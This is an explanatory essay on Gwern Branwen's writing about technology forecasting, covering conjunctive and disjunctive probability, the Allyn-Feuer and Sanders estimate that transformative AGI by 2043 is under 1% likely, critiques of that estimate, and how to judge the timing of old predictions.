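# Gwern's "Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths"

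## What the essay argues

*Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths*, a 2014 essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that pessimists about a technology tend to picture a single way of building it, find a fault in that approach, and conclude that the technology will never arrive. The fault may be real, but only one approach has to work, and there are usually others besides the one the pessimist examined.

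Branwen is a pseudonymous writer and researcher who runs gwern.net, which covers AI, psychology, statistics, Bitcoin, darknet markets and self-experiments. Branwen was early to believe that language models would keep improving with more computing power and data, but recalled in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024) that the idea had at first seemed like magical thinking.

Branwen's *'forecasting' directory* lists the essay under 2014. *June 2014 News*, an issue of the gwern.net newsletter, already contains the essay's central complaint, in a passing criticism of a cryonics analysis that "only uses conjunctions and never disjunctions". The essay has changed since then, and now mentions Mimblewimble, a privacy design for cryptocurrencies that dates from 2016. In *Changelog*, Branwen admits to a way of writing "often so incremental" that readers have trouble following it. Some of the essay's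 predictions may therefore have been written after 2014, which matters to anyone scoring them.

The subtitle comes from a 1941 short story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which a scholar has written a novel where every possible outcome of an event happens and each leads to further forks. Branwen uses the image more narrowly, to make the point that an inventor needs only one of the possible paths to work.

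### The critic and the forecaster

Branwen illustrates the mistake with an abstract example in which a goal D depends on a component C1, which depends on B1, which depends on A1. A critic who shows that A1 will probably fail has shown that this system will probably fail, and Branwen grants that such criticism is useful to the engineers building it. But someone may still achieve D by replacing A1 with A2 or A3, doing without A altogether, or switching to a different design made of parts X1, Y1 and Z1. The critic, who is asking whether this particular system might fail, stops at the first plausible fault, while the forecaster keeps looking after one design has failed because the question is whether any system could achieve D.

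Branwen's plainest example is flight. A critic of the Montgolfier brothers' balloon or the Wright brothers' airplane could have said correctly that neither would ever lead to flying like a bird, but would have been wrong to add that human flight was impossible, because balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all get people off the ground without flapping wings. Some large projects, such as the Manhattan and Apollo programs, have deliberately pursued several routes to the same goal in parallel. Branwen also compares research to computer hacking, where an attacker who cannot get through the firewall can try the printer, or phone the secretary and pretend to be the chief executive.

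### The arithmetic of routes

The argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of goal. People reach a *conjunctive* goal only if every one of several steps succeeds. They reach a *disjunctive* goal if any one of several routes succeeds, where a route is one complete way of reaching the goal, or of getting past one step towards it. For a conjunctive goal with independent steps, whose chances of success are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability of success is

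P(conjunctive goal) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For a disjunctive goal it is easier to start from the chance that everything fails. If the routes are independent and have chances q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₘ, then

P(disjunctive goal) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)

Adding a required step can only lower the probability that all the steps succeed, while the probability that at least one route works can only rise as routes are added. Branwen therefore holds that a forecaster who considers only some of the routes will underestimate the chance of success.

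Real projects mix the two. Suppose a technology needs three steps, and there is only one way to do each, with a 50% chance of working. The technology's chance of success is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If engineers instead have three independent ways to do each step, each with a 50% chance, a step fails only when all three ways fail. That happens 12.5% of the time, so each step succeeds 87.5% of the time. The chance of completing all three steps is then 0.875³, or about 67%, even though every step is still necessary.

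Some of that gain comes from assuming that any solution to the first step works with any solution to the second. If the engineers instead have three self-contained designs, each with its own three steps that each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one design works is 1 − 0.875³, or about 33%.

Independence matters even more. Routes past the same step often rely on the same physics, materials or funder, so they tend to fail together. Suppose each route still has a 50% chance of working overall, but each step has a 40% chance of an obstacle that blocks all its routes. Each route must then work about 83% of the time (0.5 divided by 0.6) when there is no obstacle. In those cases, at least one of the three routes works more than 99% of the time (1 − (1/6)³). Each step therefore succeeds a little under 60% of the time, and all three succeed about 21% of the time. Adding routes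 hardly helps, because even a hundred past each step would leave the technology's chance of success below 21.6% (0.6³). A hundred independent routes past each step would make success almost certain.

Branwen gives no such calculation, and the strength of the essay's argument depends largely on how independent the routes are. In one of the essay's examples, Thomas Edison knew that many people had failed to make a useful electric lightbulb, and then failed with hundreds of variants himself. Branwen takes this to mean only that Edison had to keep trying filaments until one worked. That is right if the routes are independent, because the third route still has a 50% chance after two failures. With the shared obstacle just described, two failures raise the probability of the obstacle from 40% to 96%, and the third route's chance drops to about 3%. A long run of failures can be strong evidence that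 the next attempt will fail, or almost none, depending on whether the attempts failed for the same reason. Edison's story is told after he succeeded, so a forecaster cannot use it to work out whether the next inventor's failures share a cause.

### Why critics overlook routes

Branwen attributes the pessimists' error to *functional fixedness*, the failure to see that an object or component could be used or replaced in an unfamiliar way. The standard illustration is the candle problem, a creativity test in which people have to make a candle holder out of a few common objects. In Branwen's version, these include a box of soap and some thumbtacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf, which people miss if they see the box only as a container for soap. Branwen suspects that they feel a little cheated when somebody else solves it.

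Critics of a technology make the same mistake when they confuse a component with the job it does. One of Branwen's examples is virtual reality. Suppose a headset needs 4K resolution for each eye, and graphics chips cannot draw that many pixels fast enough. The headset could still work, because the picture only has to look sharp to the wearer. A technique called foveated rendering achieves this by drawing in full detail only the region the eye is looking at, so nobody has to make chips fast enough to draw every pixel sharply.

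The analogy to the candle problem makes the optimist's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because whoever sets a candle problem already knows it has a solution, while nobody knows whether an unbuilt machine can be made to work.

Branwen applies the same reasoning to trends. A single technique usually improves along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. Vacuum tubes, the switches in the first electronic computers, could shrink only so far for physical reasons. A critic could have proved this and concluded that computers would always fill a room, but transistors replaced the tubes and began a new curve. Branwen suggests that any exponential trend may turn out to consist of *stacked sigmoids*, a series of S-shaped curves from different techniques that together look like one long exponential. For example, if a new technique arrives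 every ten years and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the total grows tenfold a decade, with some ripples, even though every technique levels off.

A correct argument about one technique's limits therefore does not show that the whole trend will stop. Branwen goes further and says that showing this "would require proving that no alternatives would be found". That standard is fair for a proof, but a forecaster deals in probabilities and can doubt that a successor will arrive on schedule without proving that none exists. LessWrong's *Technological forecasting*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, adds that an exponential looks exactly like the early part of a curve that will later flatten, and that every exponential in the real world has eventually stopped. Past handovers from one technique to the next are some evidence that engineers in a field have other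 options, but they do not show that the next technique exists.

### When one broken step is enough

Branwen accepts some conjunctive arguments. The best ones appeal to a limit, such as one from thermodynamics or information theory, that rules out a goal for every possible design.

Branwen illustrates good and bad disproofs with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A valid disproof would show that all the relevant information in the brain disappears within minutes or hours of death, leaving nothing for any future technology to revive. The invalid disproof guesses a 10% chance for each of four conditions and multiplies them to get one in ten thousand: the patient dies in a hospital, vitrification (cooling into a glass-like state without ice) happens within a few hours, the cryonics organization Alcor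 avoids bankruptcy, and doctors can regrow a healthy body. Branwen replies that hardly any of these conditions is really required. People can die elsewhere and still reach a preservation team, and nobody knows how soon vitrification must happen. A bankrupt organization's patients do not necessarily thaw, and patients might welcome outcomes other than a regrown body.

These replies refute the chain as stated, but a more careful critic could rebuild it by describing each link by its function. Someone must keep the patient cold until revival, even if Alcor does not survive, and there must be some way to restore the person, though it may not require a new body. Each requirement can be met in several ways, so the calculation becomes the mixed one from the worked example. The resulting probability would be well above one in ten thousand but could still be low. Branwen's objection rules out only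 treating one favored way of meeting a requirement as the requirement itself.

Branwen also warns that an impossibility theorem may be correct but irrelevant. A proof that no algorithm can be 100% accurate does not matter much if the errors fall on inputs that never come up, or if an approximation is good enough for every practical purpose. Branwen says the same about arguments from computational complexity, such as those that appeal to the hardness of protein folding or of the logic problem 3-SAT.

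The other acceptable case is a true bottleneck, a step that every version of the technology needs and that has no good substitute. Branwen's example is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed human embryos over many generations in the laboratory by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. Branwen thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for those conversions, so if it fails, the whole cycle fails. Branwen therefore bets on genome synthesis, a rival approach with several methods to choose from.

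This exception is harder to apply than the first. A law of physics is the same for every forecaster, but a bottleneck is a step for which the forecaster can't think of an alternative. Branwen finds this same weakness in critics. The essay has no test for telling a step with only one route from a step with other routes that nobody has noticed yet, and it gives no guidance on how long a forecaster should look for them.

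### Six questions for a forecaster

Branwen closes with six questions to ask about any technology. The first is whether powerful theories such as thermodynamics, evolution or economics put hard constraints on the whole system. It comes first because a yes could provide a valid disproof and settle the matter. The three theories are not equally strict, since a design that breaks the laws of thermodynamics will not work, while one that looks uneconomic may become viable if a price falls.

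The second question is about the technology's parts. The forecaster divides the technology by function, counts the ways to perform each function, and looks for a step that nobody can get around, redefine or overcome by brute force. This question comes closest to the formulas above. It gives the number of routes past each step, and the search for a bottleneck may reveal an obstacle that all the routes share.

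Gwern next asks whether past improvement has been linear or exponential, what happens if the trend continues for twenty years, and whether an exponential trend is really a stack of sigmoids. A stack would show that people in the field have changed techniques before and kept making progress.

The fourth question concerns experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. It is meant to identify improvement that comes from making more of something, without any particular breakthrough. Branwen uses a decline of 5% per doubling as an example and asks how much new demand the lower prices would create. That rate is slow on its own. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in production, would cut the cost by about 40%, and halving it would take more than a ten-thousandfold increase. The question also covers inputs that only accumulate,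 such as the number of human genomes sequenced so far.

Branwen's fifth question is whether a technology can benefit from progress in other fields. A technology that runs on processors, memory or graphics chips gets better when they do, even if nobody in its own field has a new idea. The same holds if software or statistics can replace expensive hardware or human labor, or if the work can be split among many machines. The last question is how skilled the people who have tried to optimize the technology were, and how much inefficiency they have left. A neglected field probably has more easy gains left than one that excellent engineers have worked on for decades.

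Only the first two questions bear directly on whether a working route exists. The other four are about how fast a technology improves and how cheap it becomes, but Branwen does not use them to predict a date. In the question about trends, Branwen dismisses misjudging the date over a twenty-year extrapolation as "a minor error of timing". The essay is about whether a technology arrives, and Branwen leaves the question of when to a companion piece, *Timing Technology*. But elsewhere in the essay Branwen asks two questions that a forecaster who accepts a twenty-year error cannot answer: whether people will achieve a goal "in 10 years", and whether the resolution of virtual reality headsets will still be a problem after the same interval.

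## The opposing case: multiplying the steps to advanced AI

Branwen's argument is weakest when a forecast has a deadline. Even if some route to a technology is bound to work eventually, people must finish every step it depends on in time. The more steps there are, the stronger the case for a conjunctive forecast, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use this method and estimate a probability of 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer was then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting competitions. They also answer the objection that such a forecast overlooks alternative routes.

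They wrote for a contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI) held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They took the contest's definition of AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and called this *transformative AGI*. This high bar excludes an AI that outperforms people at everything but is very expensive to run, as well as a cheap one that fails at many common jobs.

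### Ten steps and one small number

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the path to transformative AGI into ten steps, all with the same deadline of 2043.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
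| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and manufacturers build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

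The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This theorem holds whether or not the events are independent, so a critic of the forecast has to show that some steps are not required or that some probabilities are wrong.

No single step accounts for the low result. The five derailment steps have a combined chance of 38%, so removing them all raises the result only to about 1%. Making only the cost step certain raises it to about 2.5%, and making both changes raises it to less than 7%. The average probability of the ten steps (the geometric mean) is about 58%. It would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for the product to reach 50%.

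Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. They consider whether this could be unfair because they overlooked parallel routes or judged each step without properly assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, and they deny doing either.

They answer the objection about parallel routes by arguing that their steps are generic. The first step requires only that some set of algorithms works, so its 60% is meant to cover every approach researchers might try. The cryonics critic could make the same repair by describing each link in the chain by its function. Their one specific commitment is that any transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories. That is a reasonable bet over twenty years, since a rival kind of hardware would need its own factories.

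They say they conditioned their estimates by imagining a world already on its way to transformative AGI. In that world, chips are very cheap and efficient by 2023 standards, and companies build chip factories and power plants far faster. They also expect such a world to have a higher risk of disruption from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so not all the adjustments favor AGI.

Much of their pessimism is about timing. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, so a reader could accept their whole analysis and still think a route to AGI probably exists.

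### When one factor can make up for another

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a long critical comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had posted a summary of the paper. He called their case "very unnecessarily conjunctive" and compared it to a mistake about normal distributions, or bell curves. If five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above their own averages is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Someone who wants the first probability but calculates the second will be far too pessimistic, because a large surplus in one quantity can make up for shortfalls in the others.

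In parts of AI progress, a gain in one factor can make up for a shortfall in another. The cost of an hour of AI work depends on how many operations the software needs and on the price of each operation, so an algorithm that needs a thousandth of the operations can run at the same cost on chips that are a thousand times less efficient. Christiano made a similar argument about robots: a very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies much better than a human's. "Cheap, good robots" therefore can't be given a probability of its own, because how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is.

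Sanders disagreed about the robots, saying that existing robot bodies were not good enough for most human jobs, even with a human-level AI in control. As evidence, Sanders noted that many people worldwide would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone hires them to do it.

Sanders replied to the comparison with bell curves that the forecast multiplies conditional probabilities, some of them far higher than the unconditional ones. Christiano answered that this does not help, and the example supports him. If the five quantities are independent, the fifth still has a 50% chance of being above average after the other four have been, so the product of the conditional probabilities is still 1 in 32. That is the correct probability that all five are above average, but their sum can be above average even when some of them are not. Conditioning can correct the probability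 given to a step, but it does not make an optional step necessary.

The comparison does not fit all ten steps equally well. Christiano withdrew part of it on a closer reading, because the cost step already lets software and hardware gains combine. But that made the earlier steps harder to interpret, since an AI that can do a person's work for less than $25 an hour must already have algorithms that work. The chain rule allows for this overlap if the 16% for cost fully accounts for the earlier successes. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the difficulty of cheap AI partly without assuming those successes, they counted some of the same difficulty more than once.

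Christiano suspected a similar problem in the paper's use of self-driving cars. The paper cited slow progress on these cars as a sign both that the algorithms were inadequate and that learning from the real world takes a long time. Its estimates of the brain's computing power implied a third explanation, that the cars' computers were much too weak. Any one of these could explain the slow progress, so the cars are poor evidence for all three obstacles at once.

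They also disagreed about how fast an AI could learn. Christiano pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years and that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once. Christiano expected that training 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the time needed at least tenfold. Sanders replied that if researchers did not have the algorithms until 2038, an AGI would have only a few years left to learn nearly every human job, and that running many copies might not save enough time. Sanders argued that an AI must learn tasks like driving a car or teaching a child to swim partly from real events, which take time. A program can practice Go much faster because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and score the result.

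Among the derailment steps, Christiano saw the 70% for war as a discount for delay, and thought a list of things that might slow AI down belonged beside a list of things that might speed it up. Sanders explained that 70% is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. By that definition the step is required, but its probability depends on how early the technology would otherwise arrive. A war that causes a three-year delay would push a project due in 2042 past the deadline, but not one due in 2033, so anyone who becomes more optimistic about the technical steps should become more optimistic about this one too.

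Sanders suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. An AI that does research well could find better algorithms, reduce costs and design robots, so one success would make most of the other steps more likely. When Sanders asked Christiano to fill in the ten probabilities, Christiano declined because it was unclear what events several of the steps referred to.

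### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, had already named the general problem the *multiple-stage fallacy* in 2016. People commit it when they make an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

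By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%. Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not show that Silver's method was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, but still imperfect, because market prices reflected months of polls and results that came after Silver made his 50% estimates the summer before.

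Yudkowsky traces the fallacy to three errors. One is treating optional steps as required, which is Branwen's complaint, though Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the crude form of this error by keeping their steps generic. But Christiano's bell curves illustrate a subtler form, in which a forecaster sets a fixed standard for each factor even though strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

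Another error is to condition too weakly on earlier successes. Silver knew about conditional probability, but a forecaster who only imagines Trump winning the early primaries will probably revise their estimates less than one who watches it happen. To judge the fifth stage properly, Silver would have had to ask what kind of candidate and electorate could have produced four surprises in a row.

Suppose, for example, that a project has five steps and there is a 50% chance that its field is in a period of rapid progress. Each step has a 90% chance of success in a rapid period and a 10% chance otherwise. At the start, each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives about 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because they mostly succeed or fail together. The chain rule gives the right answer if the forecaster raises the probability to 82% for the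 second step and to about 90% for the last three. A forecaster who raises all four later steps only to 70% gets 12%, less than half the true chance, despite conditioning on every earlier success and overlooking no routes.

Dependence therefore weakens Branwen's case for optimism, because routes that share an obstacle tend to fail together, but it also weakens the case for pessimism, because steps that share a cause tend to succeed together. In careful forecasts, conditioning too weakly on earlier steps may well be a more serious error than leaving out alternative routes. A forecaster can define the steps broadly enough to include most routes, but it is much harder to work out what one would believe after a series of surprises.

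The remaining error is a reluctance to use extreme probabilities. The market's 74% required something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Yudkowsky thought such figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone without a market to consult. People tend to choose numbers nearer the middle, and multiplying enough of those numbers makes almost anything look impossible. Sanders defended the 0.4% by calling it a product of uncertainty, since the probabilities for individual steps ranged from 16% to 95%. But a 0.4% forecast means being 99.6% sure that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043. Doubts about ten separate questions justify that confidence only if a favorable answer to one would do little to resolve the others.

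Yudkowsky recommended never using the method, which goes further than these three errors justify. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of cryonics' chance of working was Yudkowsky's worst example, replied that its probabilities were conditional. Kaufman had left out alternative routes on purpose because one seemed much more likely than the others. Kaufman also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. One reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism, noting that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen properly and stay frozen. The reader argued that if this did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely.

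In the same discussion, another reader relayed what someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered about it. That person said its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is only an anecdote, but Yudkowsky's case also rests on a few examples, chosen because they looked wrong. Neither the anecdote nor the examples show how often the method misleads people.

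### The same error in reverse

An optimist can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a technology has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 18%. A forecaster who gives each route a 10% chance would put it at 65%. Each guess is only eight percentage points too high, but together they make an unlikely technology look probable. Adding ten more routes at 10% would raise the estimate to 88%.

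This error can be harder to spot than the pessimist's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published ten numbers that anyone can dispute. Optimists often say only that there are many ways to succeed, without listing the routes or estimating their chances, so readers have nothing to check. "Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths" has this weakness, since Branwen urges forecasters to look for more routes but does not explain how to judge whether a new one has a 10% or a 0.1% chance.

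### The forecast in late 2026

The deadline is still seventeen years away, but there is new evidence on some of the steps. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI would require efficiency gains of at least 100,000-fold. At 13-fold a year, that would take about four and a half years.

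That makes 16% look low for the cost step, but Epoch AI used benchmark scores, which are fixed targets on sets of short questions. The forecast concerns the price of an hour of human-equivalent work in nearly every job, including long projects and physical labor. If no AI can yet do a task at any price, there is not yet a cost that can fall.

Robots have improved too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. These results support Christiano's view that better AI makes existing bodies more useful, but they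 do not show that robots are cheap or that manufacturers can build enough of them to do most physical work.

Self-driving cars offer a more direct test of the 2023 debate. Christiano calculated that if driving uses a tenth of the brain, then on the paper's view of the brain it might take about 10¹⁶ operations a second, even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. The computers in self-driving cars at the time managed roughly 10¹⁴. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not themselves made that claim about driving. Christiano put the chance of human-level self-driving within ten years at perhaps 80%, but admitted having lost an earlier bet by expecting robotaxis too soon.

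Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. The company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). That counts against the brain comparison, unless the cars now carry about a hundred times as much computing power as Christiano assumed. But the cars still have trouble with unusual situations, and California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure.

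Someone who took all this to justify 90% for each of the first four steps, and changed nothing else, would get about 11%. But faster progress on those steps would also encourage companies to build more chip factories, and an earlier arrival would leave more time to recover from a war or a depression. Also raising the chips and power step to 80%, and the five derailment steps to a combined 70%, brings the forecast from the original 0.4% to about 37% without adding any new route. These figures are only illustrations.

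## Foreseeing a technology without knowing its date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much less sure when transformative AGI would arrive than whether it eventually would. Branwen argues more generally in *Timing Technology* that forecasters often name the right technology, miss its date by years, and gain nothing from having been right.

Branwen's main example is *The Media Lab*, a 1988 book by the technology writer Stewart Brand about an MIT laboratory's projects and what its members expected to come of them. Reading it decades later, Branwen recognized ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s on every other page, but found very few people in it who had gone on to make a fortune. Several people in the book foresaw a pocket-sized computer, as did General Magic, a company founded in 1989, but most of the money from smartphones went to Apple and Google, which started working on them much later. Investors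 in Pets.com correctly believed that Americans would buy pet food online, but their shares became worthless. Chewy, a later company with much the same business, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021.

### Virtual reality and the ripe time

Virtual reality shows how a good idea can fail for decades. People foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. Jaron Lanier, who worked on early headsets and gloves, blamed the cost of components, especially sensors, displays and batteries. Early headsets also needed an external magnetic, ultrasonic or optical reference point to track the wearer's head. Later ones could use a built-in camera, because computers powerful enough to do the necessary calculation had become cheap.

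No virtual reality laboratory could have solved these problems alone, however large its budget. Small, sharp screens became cheap because chips improved for decades and manufacturers made billions of smartphones. Virtual reality reached its *ripe time* only after these changes. A technology's ripe time is the period when the components it depends on are good and cheap enough for it to work.

A technology may arrive well after it becomes feasible. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, said that someone could have built the company's Rift headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008, but that nobody was paying attention. Facebook bought Oculus for $2.3 billion in March 2014. Luckey made this estimate already knowing which design worked, so it may be optimistic. If it is roughly right, people could have used a perfect forecast of component prices to predict when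 a good headset would become possible, but not when somebody would build one.

### Why nobody can wait

Branwen argues that founders can't safely wait for proof that the components are ready, because one company often takes most of a new market and anyone who waits arrives after somebody else has won. Optimistic founders therefore keep trying, in case the components have just become adequate. Most of them are too early, and people see the one who happens to be on time as a visionary.

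Researchers have little incentive to warn the founders. As Luckey put it, nobody who works on virtual reality wants to publish a paper concluding that it is useless for now and that they should not have a job for twenty years. Investors, meanwhile, usually cannot buy shares in a technology as a whole. There were 272 car companies in 1909. Three came to dominate, and two of those later went bankrupt. Someone who knew in 2000 that a social network would make its founder a billionaire could not have bought shares in Facebook, which did not yet exist and later stayed private through much of its growth.

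This argument applies to people who must bet on one company at one moment. A rough date is more useful to a large funder such as DARPA, the American defense research agency. DARPA could use Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, to estimate to within a decade or so when computing power would be sufficient, and then fund whichever other components were lagging. Branwen accepts this and concludes that forecasts help society even when they do not help the forecaster.

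### Thompson sampling

Branwen compares the repeated attempts to *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. The usual illustration is a gambler facing several slot machines, who must divide the plays between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. The gambler repeats four steps:

1. Describe what the results so far suggest about each machine, as a probability distribution over its possible success rates.
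2. Draw one success rate at random from each distribution.
3. Play the machine with the highest draw.
4. Update that machine's distribution with the result.

The gambler plays each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. Suppose machine A has paid out on three of ten plays, machine B has lost both of its plays, and the gambler began by treating every success rate as equally likely. B still has a 33% chance of being the better machine, so the gambler picks it for the next play a third of the time. If B reaches ten straight losses while A's record stays the same, that chance falls to about 4.5%. After thirty losses it is about 0.3%, but it never reaches zero.

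Branwen sees a similar pattern in startups. Many founders try a new idea, most give up when it fails, and now and then somebody tries again. Each retry may look irrational for the founder, but society benefits from having somebody check. Checking matters more when an idea's prospects can change, as a technology's do when its components improve. For example, the failure of thirty headsets in the 1990s is weak evidence that one made from smartphone parts would fail.

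Branwen suggests that investment firms keep a list of attractive ideas that have failed and fund them again after 2.5 years, then 5, 10 and 20, or whenever computing costs fall tenfold. Lengthening the gaps limits the losses on a bad idea, but a good one could become workable early in the last gap and then go unfunded for almost twenty years. The cost rule suits virtual reality better, because expensive computing caused the earlier failures and the rule prompts a new attempt once computing is cheaper.

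The comparison describes a sensible way to spread attempts over time, but real investors often don't follow it. Branwen's example is the rush into green energy startups, many of which failed together, so investors learned much the same lesson many times over.

### How success distorts the record

Branwen blames two biases for the belief that successful founders knew what they were doing. *Survivorship bias* is judging from the cases people remember, which are mostly successes. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see a past outcome as more predictable than it was. Google's founders tried to sell it to AltaVista, Excite and Yahoo, and the company took four years to find a profitable business model, which it copied from a competitor's advertising auctions. In hindsight, though, Google's success looks certain because its search engine was so good.

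The same biases weaken Branwen's evidence about forecasters. *The Media Lab* and the laboratory it describes are both famous, and people may remember them partly because so many of the predictions came true. A reader who knows about smartphones will also recognize one in a vague description. Branwen's examples show that some people foresaw a technology and mistimed it, but they don't show how often forecasters predict technologies that never arrive.

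### Reading an old prediction fairly

An old prediction often combines four claims that are best judged separately: that a technology can work, that people will want it, when it will arrive, and who will succeed with it. Videophones appeared at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and did not catch on, and people later cited them as proof that nobody wanted to be seen during a call. Branwen thinks the early videophones were not good enough, and that smartphone video calls showed the demand had been there. On this reading, the early enthusiasts were right about feasibility and demand but wrong about the date.

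To judge a forecast fairly, a reader also needs to know the forecaster's probability and any conditions attached. It helps to know what contemporaries expected, because a correct prediction shows little skill if everyone made it. The reader also needs to know how the prediction came to be remembered and which others people have forgotten.

In 1970, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a 1969 poll of AI researchers. By Branwen's account, most of them expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, or between 1979 and 2069. They can seem absurdly optimistic or farsighted, depending on whether one remembers the early or the late end of that range. The range has not yet been proved wrong, but it is so wide that it would have helped hardly anyone decide when to start. It also does not show which dates the researchers thought most likely.

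Michie also reported fair agreement that hardware was not the main obstacle. Branwen considers this a serious mistake, since the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million. The researchers may have given a reasonable range while misunderstanding the main obstacle. A poll has an advantage over a famous remark because it records the views of a whole group, including people whose opinions would otherwise have been lost.

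The physicist Enrico Fermi is a harder case. In 1939 he told his colleague Leo Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was overseeing the first one. The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky both used this story to warn against trusting experts who dismiss a technology. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) replies to them using a footnote from Ord's own book. Fermi, asked what he meant by "remote possibility", said ten percent. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that people may die.

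Fermi's estimate was about feasibility and gave no date, so it is poor evidence that experts misjudge timing. Aird adds that the estimate may have been well calibrated, since one in ten events rated at 10% should happen. If the case had been picked at random, the outcome would still be some evidence against Fermi's calibration, because it is five times as likely if events he rated at 10% happen half the time as it is if they happen a tenth of the time. But people retell the story because the unlikely thing happened. Aird suspects that Ord and Yudkowsky chose their cases for the same reason, and argues that anyone looking for a few striking failures could find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

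Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that the exact figure hardly matters. Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he ran one, so, in this reader's view, most of the information needed for a good forecast must have been missing. The same reader saw little practical difference between a wrong forecast and one worded so badly that it misleads people. Aird replied that the two need different remedies, because asking for a number, as someone did with Fermi, can fix bad wording but not bad judgment.

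Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, pointed out that even hand-picked cases are informative when there are few to pick from. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and two of them (nuclear weapons and airplanes) surprised almost everyone, the rate of such surprises is at least 2%. That is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but it is far from showing that experts are usually wrong.

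### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

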